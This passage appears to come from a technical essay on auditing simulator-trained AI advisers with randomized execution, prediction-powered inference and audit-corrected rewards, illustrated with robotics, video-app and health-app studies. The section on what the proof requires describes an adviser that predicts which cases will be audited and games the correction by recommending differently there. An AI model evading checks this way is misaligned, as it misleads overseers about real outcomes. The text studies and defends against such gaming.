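In a hypothetical trial, 60% of patients who get a digital twin, a glucose sensor and a weekly call from a coach reach their glucose target, compared with 30% under usual care. If the sensor and coach alone would have brought 55% of patients to the target, the twin contributed only 5 of the 30 percentage points. To measure its contribution, the trial would need a third group with the same sensor and coach, but with treatment chosen in some simpler way. A researcher who wants to know whether to trust the twin's scores needs that group, though a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole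 service may not.

Even the third group would show only whether the twin's recommendations are useful, not whether its predictions are right. Suppose the twin predicts that diet A will lower patients' glucose by 3 mmol/L and diet B by 1, so everyone in the twin group gets diet A. Their glucose falls by 2, more than in the other groups, and the trial is a success. But if diet B would have lowered it by 2.5, the twin recommended the wrong diet. To detect this, researchers would have to record both predictions in advance, randomly assign patients to the two diets, and compare the predicted difference with the real one.

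A separate test compared RL-DITR's glucose forecasts with records, but only for doses that patients received. As a result, neither that test nor the trial checked the model's predictions for the doses the policy rejected.

### Which policies reach a trial

Published trials probably make simulator-optimized advice look better than it is. Suppose researchers test 20 simulator-optimized policies and 8 of them beat existing practice. If they publish all 8 successes but only 3 of the 12 failures, readers will see a success rate of 73% instead of 40%.

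The papers show some of this selection. An earlier version of Koster and colleagues' rule also competed against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules with real players, but the paper doesn't report those votes. Zheng and colleagues chose Camelback from several policies that had matched or beaten the other taxes in simulation, and they mention that policies with more randomness transferred less well. Both choices are normal during development, but they mean that the published results describe the policies that were selected, not how simulator-trained policies usually perform with real people.

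Many policies are never tried on people. Zhao describes research on healthcare as rich in policies but poor in evidence from interventions. Studies of mobile health apps more often randomize, but frequently measure an immediate reaction, such as whether someone responds to a message, instead of lasting health.

The policies that reach a trial often stay close to existing practice. The penalty at Taobao kept the engine's actions near the recorded ones, and RL-DITR learned to imitate doctors, who could also overrule it. These precautions were sensible, and the one at Taobao improved real sales. But because of them, the trials provide little evidence about advice that departs sharply from what people already do, which is where simulators are least reliable.

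A successful trial also leaves the rejected options untested. If a simulator scores 50 treatments and the top one does well in patients, the other 49 scores could still be badly wrong, and one of those treatments could be better. Democratic AI is a partial exception, because people also tried three rules that the simulator had ranked below the AI's. The simulator had predicted that the liberal egalitarian rule would be the hardest to beat and the strict egalitarian rule the easiest, and the real votes came out in that order. For most advisers, checking the scores of rejected options would mean still carrying out some of them at random after the adviser is in use.

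## How randomized execution audits correct a simulator's scores

A *randomized execution audit* carries out options in a random sample of cases, with known probabilities, and compares the real outcomes with the simulated scores. Unlike old records, it gives a trainer the outcomes of options that people would otherwise not have taken, in cases that nobody picked for hidden reasons.

Suppose an adviser recommends a treatment for each of 10,000 patients, and doctors normally use their own judgement. An audit takes five steps:

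1. Before treatment starts, the auditor records the adviser's recommendation and the simulated outcome for every patient. These scores stay fixed.
2. A computer draws a random sample of the patients.
3. For each patient in the sample, a lottery with known probabilities decides which option the doctor carries out.
4. The auditor records the real outcome, using the same definition and follow-up period as the simulator.
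5. The auditor subtracts the simulated outcome from the real one in each audited case and averages these errors for each option.

The *audit probability* $p$ is the chance that the audit carries out a given option in a given case. If the sample contains 4% of the patients and the lottery gives the recommended option and its alternative equal chances, each option has an audit probability of 2%.

Doctors will also give the recommended drug to some patients outside the sample. The auditor must exclude these patients' outcomes because they may be confounded.

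In world 1 of the earlier two-worlds example, the fitted simulator predicts 60% survival with treatment and 80% without, but assigning treatment by lottery would show about 75% and 55%. Adding the average errors, +15 and −25 points, to the predictions changes the estimated effect of treatment from −20 points to the correct +20.

### Correcting the average

*Prediction-powered inference* is a method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real outcomes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

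$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited}} (Y_i - S_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the simulated score of case $i$, $Y_i$ its real outcome, $N$ the number of simulated cases and $n$ the number of audited ones. The method makes no assumption about how good the predictions are. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace this formula to the "difference estimator" of survey statistics, and it is also a form of the doubly robust estimator in which the auditor sets the probabilities instead of guessing them.

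In an invented example, the simulator predicts an average recovery rate of 68% for 10,000 patients on the recommended treatments. The audit carries out the recommendation for 200 of them (2%), and their recovery rate is 8 percentage points lower than predicted. The corrected estimate is 68 − 8 = 60%.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how much the errors vary. Suppose real outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.49, the errors 0.30 and the simulated scores 0.39. The standard error is then

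$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30^2}{200} + \frac{0.39^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.022,$$

against $0.49/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.035$ for the average of the 200 audited outcomes alone. Without the simulator, the auditor would need about 516 audits to be equally precise. More simulation would barely help, since even an unlimited number of simulated patients would only reduce the standard error from 0.0216 to 0.0212.

The simulator in this example is good, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.79 with the real outcomes. If its errors had a standard deviation of 0.55, the standard error would be at least 0.039, and the auditor would do better to ignore the simulator. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes PPI++, a later version of the method that adjusts how much weight the predictions get. With the best weighting and many simulated cases, a correlation of $r$ reduces the number of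 real outcomes needed by a fraction of $r^2$.

The same formula works for digital twins of survey participants, with a random sample of real participants in place of the audited patients. But at the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues measured for their twins, the saving would be only about 4%.

Confidence intervals based on these standard errors rely on a normal approximation, which can be poor in small audits. For outcomes with known limits, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) instead gives intervals that are valid for any number of real trials.

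### How many audits it takes

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an average error of $b$, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no error. The number of audits is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{b^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. With $\sigma = 0.30$ and $b = 0.05$, this gives about 280 audits. Halving the error to be detected quadruples the number to about 1,130. (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning studies of this kind.)

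The number of audits needed doesn't depend on the total number of cases. A hospital with 14,000 patients needs to audit 2% of them to reach 280, while a website with a million users needs to audit fewer than three in 10,000. This favours advisers with many clients, because each client is less likely to have a lottery decide for them.

Choosing between two options takes more audits than scoring one, because both simulated outcomes can be wrong. To detect that a simulator overstates drug A's advantage over drug B by 5 points, the auditor needs about 565 audits of each drug.

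A simulator's scores may be wrong on average even if audits find no significant error. If 200 audits show an average error of zero, the 95% interval still runs from about −4 to +4 points, so a simulated advantage of 3 points could be entirely due to error.

### Putting the correction into the reward

An auditor can also correct the reward that trains the adviser. Let $\xi$ be 1 if the audit carries out the recommended option and 0 if it does not. The *audit-corrected reward* is

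$$\tilde R = S + \frac{\xi}{p}\,(Y - S).$$

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this expression for each case when estimating averages. The reward is the simulated score, and in audited cases it also includes the simulator's error divided by the audit probability.

The expected reward equals the expected real outcome, whatever the simulator predicts. To see this, fix a case and a recommendation. The score $S$ is then a fixed number, and $\xi$ is 1 with probability $p$, regardless of how the case would turn out. Therefore

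$$E[\tilde R] = S + \frac{1}{p}\big(p\,E[Y] - p\,S\big) = S + E[Y] - S = E[Y].$$

The simulated score cancels, so an adviser gains nothing on average by recommending options that the simulator overrates.

In the earlier example with two phones, training favours phone A because the world model scores it at 80% instead of the real 60%, while phone B correctly gets 70%. With a 2% audit, recommending A earns 0.80 in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, it earns an average of 0.80 − 0.20/0.02 = −9.2. The overall average is

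$$0.98 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times (-9.2) = 0.60,$$

which is phone A's real satisfaction rate. Phone B earns 0.70, so training now favours B.

The price is noise. At an audit probability of 2%, an error of 0.5 becomes a correction of 25, in a reward that otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The variance of the reward across cases is

$$\text{Var}(\tilde R) = \text{Var}(Y) + E\big[(Y-S)^2\big]\Big(\frac{1}{p} - 1\Big).$$

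With the figures from the 10,000-patient example and no average error, this gives a standard deviation of about 2.2, compared with 0.49 if doctors carried out every recommendation. A trainer would need about 19 times as many cases to average out the extra noise, though only 2% of them would need a real outcome.

A more accurate simulator reduces the noise. If the simulator predicted 0.6 for every patient, the standard deviation would be 3.5 instead of 2.2. The simulator's accuracy still affects how fast the adviser learns, but with enough audits it no longer determines which advice scores highest.

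Trainers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but capping these corrections would bring back the incentive to exploit the simulator. Suppose the trainer limits each correction to 10 points in either direction. An option overrated by 0.5 points should lose 25 points in 2% of cases, but with the cap it loses only 10. The average correction is then 0.2 points, which leaves the adviser with an undeserved gain of 0.3. Raising the audit probability to 10% would reduce the correction from 25 points to 5 without adding bias.

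The proof also covers only averages over new lotteries. If training repeatedly reuses the same 200 audited patients, the adviser can learn which treatments happened to go well for them. This is the optimizer's curse again, with chance in the audit taking the place of errors in the simulator. The trainer therefore needs fresh audits as the adviser's recommendations change, and a final group of audited cases not used in training.

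### What the proof requires

The adviser must not be able to predict or influence the result of the lottery. If the phone adviser could predict which customers the auditor would check, it could recommend B to them and A to everyone else. Its average reward would be 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80, although only about 60% of customers would be satisfied. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the lottery after the adviser has committed to a recommendation.

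Every option whose simulated score the reward is meant to correct needs a positive audit probability. If an option never comes up in the lottery, its reward is always the simulated score. Training would then push the adviser towards such options, because they are the only ones for which an overrated score still raises the reward. A hospital that won't let a lottery decide on an amputation therefore shouldn't let an adviser trained on this reward recommend one based on a simulated score.

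The audit itself must not change outcomes. Suppose nurses watch audited patients more closely. If this raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points whatever the treatment, every option looks 5 points better than it is and the ranking stays the same. But if the closer attention helps only patients on drug A, training will favour A for a benefit that disappears outside the audit.

The probabilities in the formula have to be the real ones. If the auditor enters 2% but doctors carry out only a random half of the options drawn, the true probability is 1%. The correction then removes only half of each error, and the adviser keeps the other half of any gain from exploiting the simulator. (If doctors skip the cases that look risky, the problem is worse, and the next section returns to it.)

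As with the doubly robust estimator, the outcomes used to correct the simulator's scores must be separate from those used to fit the simulator. A developer can still improve the simulator during the audit. The sequential method of Zrnic and Candès updates the model as real outcomes arrive, but each prediction and audit probability depends only on earlier cases.

### The same condition in decision markets

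Research on paying human experts for honest forecasts has led to the same requirement, that every option have some chance of being carried out. In a *decision market*, experts forecast what would happen under each option, and the decision maker uses their forecasts to choose. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. An early design by Robin Hanson cancelled the forecasts for options that nobody carried out.

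Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how this can reward lying. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert says so, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for A is never tested. If the expert instead pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert can expect to profit from raising the forecast for A to 70%.

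Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make an honest forecast strictly better than any other, whatever the expert believes, only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the manager will never choose. For any given report, both expect the same payment, so no payment rule can make each of them do better with their own honest report than with the other's.

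If every option has a chance, dividing the payment by that chance solves the problem. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the manager chooses option $a$, and $s_a$ the expected payment for the forecast about $a$ under an ordinary rule that rewards accuracy. The expert then expects

$$\sum_a p_a\,\frac{s_a}{p_a} = \sum_a s_a,$$

which doesn't depend on what the manager is likely to choose, so the expert can't gain by steering the decision. The audit-corrected reward divides by the audit probability for the same reason. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those that are less likely to come up.

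The drawbacks are similar too. The manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. Making this rarer increases the payments when it happens, and the manager's worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability of choosing an option approaches zero. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception in which experts report simultaneously, without seeing each other's forecasts, so each may already be uncertain enough about the final choice that no lottery is needed.

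A decision maker who wants only a recommendation doesn't need a randomized audit. Chen and colleagues show that paying a single expert a share of the project's profit gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option, so the decision maker can always follow the recommendation. An AI adviser could similarly learn from real outcomes alone if people always followed its advice. But this approach doesn't provide reliable forecasts for the other options, and it doesn't help when doctors override the adviser.

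### Errors that differ between patients

Correcting a simulator's average error can leave an adviser's choices wrong. Suppose drug A is really 5 points better than drug B for younger patients and 5 points worse for older ones. The simulator scores B correctly, but underrates A by 10 points for younger patients and overrates it by 10 for older ones. If the two groups are the same size, the average error is zero, so an audit of the average finds nothing to correct. Yet an adviser that follows the simulated scores will give each group the wrong drug.

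The auditor can instead estimate the error separately for each group and recalibrate the simulator, but this takes many more audits. Detecting an error of 5 points in each of ten groups requires 280 audits per group, or 2,800 in total. If the auditor spreads 200 audits over the ten groups, each group's correction has a standard error of 6.7 points, and applying it in full could easily make the scores worse. Shrinking the group corrections towards the overall average reduces this risk.

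A recalibrated simulator can still be wrong within a group, and an adviser trained in it will tend to find the patients whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. The theorem of Fawkes and colleagues also rules out checking every narrow group. The audit-corrected reward doesn't require anyone to define the groups in advance, because the lottery applies to whatever the adviser recommends. A trainer can combine the two methods by recalibrating the simulator on earlier audits and then using its scores in the corrected reward. Recalibration reduces noise, and new audits remove the remaining bias on average.

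### Auditing where the simulator is least certain

The auditor can also vary the audit probability from case to case. Zrnic and Candès show that, for a fixed expected number of audits, the estimate of the average is most precise when this probability is proportional to the typical size of the error in cases with the same recorded features. They train a second model on past errors to predict this size, which isn't known in advance.

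In the example with 10,000 patients, suppose the typical error is 0.10 for half the patients and 0.41 for the other half, which gives 0.30 overall. The best plan for 200 audits would audit about 39 patients in the first half and 161 in the second, on average. With the same split, 146 audits match the precision of 200 uniform audits.

The plan can backfire if the predicted errors are wrong. The table shows the standard error of the average with 200 expected audits, when the predictions are right and when they are exactly reversed.

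| How the auditor chooses cases | Predicted error sizes are right | Predicted error sizes are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for everyone | 0.0216 | 0.0216 |
| In proportion to predicted error | 0.0185 | 0.0335 |
| Half uniform, half in proportion | 0.0194 | 0.0254 |

When the predictions are reversed, targeting loses nearly all the benefit of having a simulator. The estimate remains unbiased, but a few large errors with large weights make it vary widely. Zrnic and Candès therefore recommend mixing in uniform sampling, and they use an even mix by default when they update the model during data collection. In this example, the mix keeps most of the gain from targeting and avoids most of the loss when the predictions are reversed.

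Confounding makes such a reversal plausible. In the two-worlds example, the simulators in an ensemble are all wrong but agree almost perfectly, so an auditor who chose cases by their disagreement would rarely audit patients like these. Predicting error sizes from earlier audits is safer, because those audits measured real errors.

Newer methods choose the next case to audit from all remaining cases, instead of deciding on each case in a fixed order. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu and colleagues prove that their version is unbiased for any number of audits. Their confidence intervals require every remaining case to have a minimum probability of being chosen. On eight datasets, their method was more efficient than the sequential method of Zrnic and Candès in the vast majority of settings. But the extra adaptivity sometimes reduced precision compared with simpler methods, including prediction-powered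 inference with uniform sampling. Uniform sampling is a sensible choice for a first audit, because the auditor doesn't yet know where the errors are.

### When to audit again

A correction can go out of date as patients or treatments change, and ordinary records may not reveal this. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps placing its usual order and sells out. Its sales records don't show whether customers would have bought more. Only a larger order could show that, and if demand hasn't grown, the shop loses money on it. Parikh and colleagues prove that any method able to detect such hidden changes must incur some loss when the untried option is worse and nothing has changed.

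They compare two ways of trying other options: a randomized experiment on a sample of units for a period fixed in advance, and exploration across all units for as long as the system runs. The experiment is better when trying a worse option is expensive and the system may not have changed, because it limits the loss. They simulated a fleet of vending machines in which stocking mistakes were expensive. Updating the simulator from ordinary sales worked best when a hidden shift in demand affected only a few machines. When the shift affected many, strategies that ran experiments did best in most scenarios.

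## What randomized execution has shown in practice, and where it fails

Robotics researchers have come closest to running the audit described in the previous section. They test a robot policy on a random sample of real tasks, then use prediction-powered inference to correct its simulated scores with the results. Video platforms and health apps also choose options at random, but mainly to collect data or improve the app. None of the studies below trained an adviser on an audit-corrected reward.

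### Robots

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that make a robot arm pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a virtual copy of each from a photograph, and scored every attempt from 0 to 1. Each test used 60 pairs of real and simulated scores, plus simulated scores for hundreds of other virtual objects.

With the first policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and using the simulator cut the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by just over a quarter. With the second, a general-purpose policy called π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over a fifth. The $r^2$ rule from the previous section would give reductions of 52% and 35%, but it assumes the best weighting of the simulator and a large number of trials. Badithela and colleagues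 gave the simulator full weight and used intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

The simulator gave no savings when π0 was tested from only three of its four starting positions. The robot did well from those three, while the fourth was harder both in reality and in simulation. Without the fourth, the correlation between simulated and real results fell to about −0.05, because the simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences that remained. A hospital simulator could similarly achieve a good correlation by separating very ill patients from the rest, yet fail to predict differences in outcome among patients of similar severity.

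The guarantee also requires the real and virtual objects to come from the same population. The extra virtual objects came from a separate library, filtered for resemblance to the real objects. If the virtual objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the corrected estimate would be too high, and more simulations wouldn't reveal the problem.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, applied the same correction to a grasping task, but measured how stable the estimates were instead of how many trials it saved. With the policy π0.5, three sets of 20 real attempts gave success rates between 55% and 75%, and a larger sample gave 65%. The correction reduced the standard deviation across the three sets from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points. For another policy, π0, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 2.9 points.

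These reductions are larger than the simulator's accuracy would suggest. The robot and simulator both succeeded or both failed in 41 of the 60 paired attempts with π0.5 and 45 of the 60 with π0, which implies correlations of about 0.32 and 0.48. By the $r^2$ rule, these correlations would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5% and 12%. Either the correction used more information than these yes-or-no results, or much of the improvement was luck, which is quite possible with only three sets.

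Robots are an easy case because researchers can nearly repeat a trial by putting the same tomato back in the same place and running a different policy. This comes close to showing both potential outcomes. A robot also always runs the policy it is assigned, and the results arrive quickly. But Badithela and colleagues note that repeated attempts from the same starting setup can end differently because of small changes in lighting or placement.

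### Random videos

A recommender's records mostly cover videos it expected the user to like, with little data on the rest. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) addressed this gap with an experiment on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. Each time the app recommended a list of videos, it chose at random whether to replace one of them with a random video from a pool of 7,583. Between April 22 and May 8, 2022, this produced 1,186,059 random insertions for the 27,285 users in the dataset.

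*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these insertions with the app's ordinary recommendations, using the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos for both. On average, people watched 34% of a video chosen by the recommender but only 13% of one inserted at random. A simulator that learned its averages from ordinary records would therefore greatly overestimate how much people watch videos shown at random. The ordinary records were more reliable for ranking the 38 content categories, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the ten most-watched categories in common. The comparison is imperfect because recommended and random videos may have appeared at different times or positions in the feed.

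They also tested how well a correction lasts by measuring the gap between ordinary and random viewing in the first nine days and using it to correct the ordinary averages for the next eight. A single correction for all categories cut the average error from 0.185 to 0.053, and a separate correction for each category cut it to 0.025.

However, better estimates did not clearly lead to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues tried two other adjustments, which remove differences between users, and used the results to pick the best 5, 10 or 20 categories. None of the six comparisons showed a reliable gain after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

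The dataset has two weaknesses as an audit. Gao and colleagues kept the probability of an insertion secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't calculate an audit-corrected reward from the data. They also removed everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which was most of the more than 200,000 users they started with. Those removed would include anyone who gave up on the app after a few dull videos, so the data may understate the harm from bad recommendations.

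### Suggestions to go for a walk

A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes each person repeatedly instead of once. Qian (2022) reviews this design, which researchers use to find out when and in what circumstances a health app should send a message.

Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, used randomized execution to test HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. For six weeks, the app chose at random, up to five times a day for each of 44 adults, whether to send a suggestion and, if so, whether to suggest a walk or a break from sitting. They then measured the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The design allowed up to 210 randomizations per person, or 9,240 in total.

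Researchers would audit a simulator with this design by recording its predictions before each lottery. Each participant would provide outcomes from many similar afternoons, some with a suggestion and some without, which is about as close as research on people gets to repeating a trial. The afternoons aren't fully comparable, though, because a participant may start ignoring the app after 100 suggestions.

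The app skipped the lottery's suggestion when its sensors showed the person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking. Such exclusions are sound as long as the lottery's result doesn't influence them. Excluding people afterwards is riskier. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalyses data on 37 HeartSteps participants and drops those who never interacted with the app, leaving 27. A simulator corrected on those 27 could still be wrong about people who ignore the app.

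*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long successor trial. Every night, an algorithm updates the probability of sending a suggestion, lowering it when a person becomes less responsive. An auditor can still use such data, but needs the probability recorded at each decision because the correction divides by it.

### Changes in the options nobody tries

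A hospital that refits its simulator only on current practice can miss changes in how well other treatments work, and the losses can grow quickly. In an invented example, doctors treat 100 patients a month with drug B, which cures 70% of them. The simulator correctly predicts that drug A would cure 60%, but then the illness changes and A's cure rate rises by one percentage point a month. Refitting on each month's patients, who all receive B, keeps the prediction for B exact but leaves the prediction for A at 60%.

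After ten months the drugs are equally good, and from then on A is better. By month 20 the hospital has missed 55 cures (1 + 2 + … + 10), and by month 30 it has missed 210. Parikh and colleagues prove that in such situations the loss can grow with the square of time, no matter how often the simulator is refitted.

Ordinary records are enough to correct the simulator's prediction for the option not taken if the same hidden cause also affects the current option in a known way. If the change in the illness also altered how patients respond to drug B, and the simulator correctly linked the two effects, refitting it on the records of patients given B would correct its prediction for drug A.

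The vending-machine simulation from the previous section covered 999 machines over 1,024 days. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy did more than about 3% better than keeping the original policy. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, recalibrating from ordinary sales gained 12 to 18% at all but the slowest rate of change. The table shows the gains when mistakes were expensive and demand rose unseen across the whole fleet.

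| Strategy | Median gain over the original policy |
|---|---|
| Randomized experiments on some machines | 72% |
| Recalibrating from ordinary sales | 51% |
| Exploring on all machines with Thompson sampling | 50% |
| Exploring on all machines with UCB | 35% |

Two standard methods for trying uncertain options are Thompson sampling, which draws at random from plausible outcomes, and UCB, which favours options that might turn out well. Thompson sampling did best when demand changed slowly. But when mistakes caused large losses and nothing had changed, it lost 87 to 96% of the original policy's value, and UCB lost 16 to 30%. For most speeds of demand change, experimenting did only about 2% worse than recalibrating.

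The procedure kept the cost of experiments low by using the simulator to estimate each one's cost in advance and staying within a budget. The real cost can exceed the estimate if the simulator is wrong. Using the simulator to choose which machines to test worked no better than choosing at random.

Experimenting is also less worthwhile if a change soon reverses. When demand reversed every 256 days in a smaller fleet, the experiments' lead over recalibration fell to 2%. All these figures come from simulations that assume stocking one machine doesn't affect sales at another.

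### When the adviser changes

An audit can also become outdated when the adviser changes. Suppose a simulator overrates drug A by 20 points and is right about drug B. Last month's adviser recommended A to 10% of patients, so an audit of its recommendations found an average error of 2 points. This month's adviser recommends A to 90%, which raises the average error to 18 points. Subtracting last month's 2 points from the new adviser's score leaves it 16 points too high.

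Keeping a separate correction for each drug helps, but an audit of 200 of last month's recommendations would include only about 20 patients on A. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the previous section, the correction for A has a standard error of 6.7 points. The auditor needs new cases because the adviser has started recommending a drug it used to recommend rarely.

### Rare errors

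Suppose a simulator makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of 10,000 cases, and an audit gives each recommendation a 2% chance of being carried out and checked. The probability that the audit includes even one of the ten is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

To raise this to 95%, the auditor would have to check about 26% of all cases. Even then, the auditor might check a wrong prediction and not recognize it as wrong. If the simulator gives a patient a 95% chance of survival and the patient dies, the prediction may still have been right.

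The audit-corrected reward remains correct on average, but a trainer who runs only one audit can't rely on that average. In 82% of ten-case audits, no case leads to a correction. In most of the rest, a single case leads to a correction 50 times the size of the error. Even if 200 audited cases contain no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

A hospital can look for some of these errors without giving anyone the treatment. Zhao recommends a period of silent deployment, in which the adviser makes recommendations but doctors don't act on them. Reviewers can then check all 10,000 recommendations for known dangers such as an excessive dose. They would still miss one that looks reasonable but harms an unusual kind of patient.

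### Delay, refusal and effects on other people

If a treatment is meant to improve five-year survival, an audit takes at least five years, and the hospital may replace the adviser several times before it ends. Auditors can instead use an earlier outcome, such as blood pressure after a month. This tests the simulator's prediction of blood pressure, but not its assumption about how blood pressure affects survival. HeartSteps has the same limitation because it counts steps over only 30 minutes.

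People may also refuse the option that the lottery assigns, or doctors may decline to give it. Suppose a simulator predicts that 70% of patients will recover on drug A. The true rate is 66%, because a fifth of patients are high-risk and only 30% of them would recover, compared with 75% of the rest. If doctors skip the high-risk patients without reporting it, the auditor will measure a recovery rate of 75% and conclude that the simulator underrates A by 5 points, when it actually overrates it by 4.

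Doctors should therefore declare exclusions before the lottery, and the adviser should not rely on the excluded patients' simulated scores, because no audit corrects them. If patients refuse after the lottery, the auditor can compare everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B, whatever they took. This measures the effect of the assignment, but not of the drug. Suppose 70% of patients accept A, which raises their recovery rate by 10 percentage points over B, and the rest take B. The difference between the groups is then 7 points. Dividing by 0.7 gives the 10-point effect for those who accept, provided that assignment has no effect on those who refuse and that nobody assigned to B takes A.

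A small audit can also miss effects on other people, just as testing a school subsidy in scattered villages doesn't show how a national subsidy would affect wages. Zhao points out that in healthcare, giving one person an appointment can delay another's.

Randomizing whole towns or hospitals can capture these effects, but it provides much less information per person. Suppose 20 hospitals treat 500 patients each, and outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.02. The 10,000 patients then provide about as much information as

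$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + 499 \times 0.02} \approx 910$$

patients randomized individually.

### When a lottery is acceptable

Researchers usually justify randomizing treatment by *equipoise*, or real uncertainty about which option is better. If nobody has good reason to prefer drug A to drug B, patients don't expect to lose anything by being assigned one at random, and later patients benefit from what doctors learn. Randomizing can still be justified when one doctor has a hunch about which drug is better, as long as well-informed doctors disagree.

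Equipoise, or uncertainty about which option is better, is harder to judge when a simulator favours one option. If its score is credible evidence that A is better, doctors have a reason to give A to everyone instead of assigning treatment by lottery. A lottery is easier to defend when the score isn't credible, because the uncertainty remains. Audits are therefore easiest to justify before anyone has reason to trust the simulator. Each good result makes another lottery harder to defend because it gives doctors more reason to follow the scores, even though the auditor still needs new cases when the patients or the adviser change.

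Refusing to randomize doesn't avoid the risk of harm. A hospital that adopts an untested adviser for all 10,000 patients exposes far more people to its mistakes than one that first tests it in a randomized audit of 200. This is a strong argument against adopting untested advice, but it doesn't justify randomly assigning patients to either a treatment that doctors know works or one they have good reason to think is worse.

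Whether randomization is acceptable also depends on stakes and consent. Kuaishou's users didn't know that some of their videos were random, so they behaved naturally, and the random videos did little worse than bore them for a few seconds. Secretly randomizing people's medication would be indefensible. Zhao similarly distinguishes mobile apps, where rapid randomization can be acceptable, from high-risk treatments, where it would be unethical.

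Doctors sometimes randomize life-and-death treatments when the profession is divided, as in the many trials of steroids for sepsis. But many of the most consequential options aren't suitable for randomization. For a particular patient, doctors usually have strong reasons either to amputate a leg or not to, and a patient wrongly assigned to amputation can't undo it. Other decisions, such as a central bank's response to a financial crisis, are too rare to randomize.

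Audits are easiest to run on choices between options that seem about equally good, where choosing the wrong one is likely to do the least harm. Good results on those choices are little evidence that the simulator scores an amputation accurately.

### Natural lotteries and staged rollouts

Sometimes chance assigns options without an experiment. Suppose patients see whichever doctor is on duty, and one doctor operates on 60% of their patients while another operates on 40%. If 72% of the first doctor's patients recover and 70% of the second doctor's do, the extra operations raised recovery by 2 percentage points. Dividing by the 20-point difference in operation rates gives a benefit of 10 points per operation. An auditor can check whether the simulator predicts the same 2-point difference between the two doctors' patients.

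This assumes that the doctors have similar patients and differ in no other way that affects recovery. It also assumes that the first doctor operates on everyone the second would operate on, plus some others. The result then applies only to those others, so it provides no evidence about patients both doctors would treat the same way, or about options that no doctor takes.

In a staged rollout, hospitals adopt an adviser in random order, and researchers compare those already using it with those still waiting. A staged rollout is often easier to accept than permanently withholding the adviser from some hospitals, especially if there aren't enough staff to introduce it everywhere at once. The order has to be random because hospitals that volunteer to go first may already be improving faster than the rest.

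Like other trials of a whole service, a staged rollout doesn't test the simulator's scores for individual options. The comparison also ends when the last hospital adopts the adviser. If the rollout takes a year, researchers can't directly compare five-year survival with and without the adviser, because by then every hospital will have used it for at least four years.
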